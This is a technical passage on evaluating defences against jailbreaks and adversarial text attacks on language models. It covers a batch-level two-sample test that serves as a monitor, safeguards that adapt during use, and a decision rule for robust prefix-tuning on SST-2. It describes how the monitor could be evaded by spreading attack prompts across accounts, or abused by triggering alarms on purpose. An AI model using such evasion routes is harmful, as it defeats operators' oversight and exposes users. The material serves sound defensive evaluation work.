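Some attacks are hard to recognise in a single exchange, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts that each look acceptable. The 2026 paper *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes looking for these attacks across groups of exchanges. It uses a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two collections come from the same source, to compare the model's internal activations on recent traffic with those on traffic known to contain no attacks. The test returns a score for how unusual the recent traffic is and the features that make it unusual. On a set of jailbreak prompts for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

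This monitor needs a collection by design, so testing it at batch size one would make no sense. How large the collection has to be depends on how rare attacks are. Consider a much simpler test, which compares only the mean of one feature. If a share *ε* of prompts are attacks and each shifts the feature by *δ* standard deviations, the mean of *n* prompts moves by about

$$\varepsilon\,\delta\sqrt{n}$$

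standard errors. With 1 percent attacks and *δ* = 3, the shift reaches three standard errors at 10,000 prompts. A service with ten requests per second collects these in about 17 minutes, and one with a request every two seconds needs more than five and a half hours. With 5 percent attacks, 400 prompts are enough. An operator could raise the share by grouping prompts by account, but an attacker could respond by spreading the prompts over many accounts.

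The monitor can still help before a reply goes out, because the server can keep the most recent prompts, add the new one and run the test at once. However, the result describes the whole collection, and a single prompt among 10,000 hardly affects it. A high score could justify stricter settings for the next requests, but it is weak evidence against the current one. With stricter settings, an attacker who sets off the alarm on purpose could also get other people's harmless requests refused. Finding the accounts responsible, reviewing their earlier conversations and training a better classifier all happen after some replies have gone out.

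### Models that learn during use

Some safeguards, such as Test-Time Immunization, carry what they learn from one request over to the next. Seto and colleagues call this online adaptation, as opposed to episodic adaptation, which resets the model after each batch.

A model that adapts online can reply first and update afterwards, so the user who triggers the update may not notice it, but the next user may have to wait. An evaluator who leaves a long pause between test requests would miss this delay. The test should therefore send long sequences of requests at realistic intervals and record both accuracy and response time from beginning to end.

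### From classification to open-ended replies

Robust prefix-tuning is hard to compare directly with these safeguards because Yang and Liu tested it only on classification with GPT-2-medium and left text generation to future work. The method relies on activations from the one position where the model predicts a label, and on training examples with a single correct answer. An open-ended reply can have hundreds of positions and many acceptable wordings.

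A service could fit the extra prefix once, on the user's prompt, and keep it for the whole reply. This would delay only the first word, but an attack that takes effect later in the reply might escape the correction. Fitting the prefix again for every token would slow down the entire reply by a factor of at least 3.5, based on the layer count above. A team that wants to protect a chatbot couldn't choose between these options using the accuracies and timings for GPT-2-medium, so it would have to start its evaluation from scratch.

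### An evaluation record

The record below lists the conditions covered by an evaluation of robust prefix-tuning with an ordinary prefix on SST-2. It follows Kadadekar's advice to test and name the exact software and batch settings that the service will use.

| Entry | Robust prefix-tuning on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| Batch rule | Adaptive batching to 12% of a 24-gigabyte card; fixed sizes in separate tests. Timeout: **missing** |
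| Range of sizes | One, two, four and adaptive. Number of sentences in the adaptive batches: **missing** |
| Accuracy at size one, no attack | 92.64% |
| Accuracy at size one, PWWS | 51.46% |
| Accuracy at size one, VIPER | 43.99% |
| Accuracy at size one, SCPN | 58.32% |
| Accuracy at size one, TextBugger | 46.73% |
| Accuracy at size one, universal trigger | 73.09% |
| Source of statistics | Kept directions from training data; no mean at size one, batch mean at larger sizes; static mean tested as a variant |
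| State kept between requests | None |
| Attacker's knowledge | At most the undefended model. Defence-aware attack: **missing** |
| Response time | 33 ms of card time per sentence with adaptive batching. Size one, slow cases and behaviour under load: **missing** |
| Serving software | PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers on NVIDIA 3090 cards. Versions and inference server: **missing** |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval at size one, calculated from the totals: about ±2.0 points for the trigger and ±2.3 for VIPER. Repeated runs, paired predictions and rounding control: **missing** |

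Most of the missing entries concern the service rather than the defence, which is normal for a research paper. A team that wants to deploy the method has to supply them itself.

### A decision rule

The team should decide in advance on the lowest acceptable accuracy *t* for clean inputs and for each attack. It then lists every batch condition the service can produce, including size one, the largest size and batches that mix clean and attacked messages. The defence passes only if, for every attack *a* and every batch condition *b*,

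$$\hat p_{a,b}-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{a,b}\,(1-\hat p_{a,b})}{n}}\;\ge\;t_a$$

where *p̂* is the measured accuracy on *n* sentences. The left side is the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval. (For shared batches, the team should resample whole batches to calculate it.) The 99th percentile of the response time must also stay within the service's limit in every condition. If the rule needs an entry that is missing, the defence doesn't pass.

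The team may leave out a condition only if the server can't produce it. Rare conditions stay in, because an attacker may be able to cause them. Engineers can shorten the list by fixing the defence batch at one, which removes the larger sizes. Testing many conditions doesn't make a wrong approval more likely, since the defence has to pass all of them. If its true accuracy is too low in even one condition, it has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that condition.

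Suppose a team requires 90 percent accuracy on clean sentences, 75 percent under the trigger and 40 percent under each of the other attacks. With batches of four, robust prefix-tuning meets all these requirements. With batches of one, its lower limit under the trigger is 71.4 percent, so it fails, although it would average about 85 percent at ten requests per second. The static mean raises the lower limit under the trigger to 86.7 percent but reduces the one under VIPER from 42.1 to 38.4 percent, so that version also fails.

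Both versions would also fail because response times and a defence-aware attack are missing. It makes sense to measure response times first, because a pass through SST-2 at batch size one takes about six minutes at a fifth of a second per sentence. If the defence turns out to be too slow, the team can skip the much longer work of building an attack against it.
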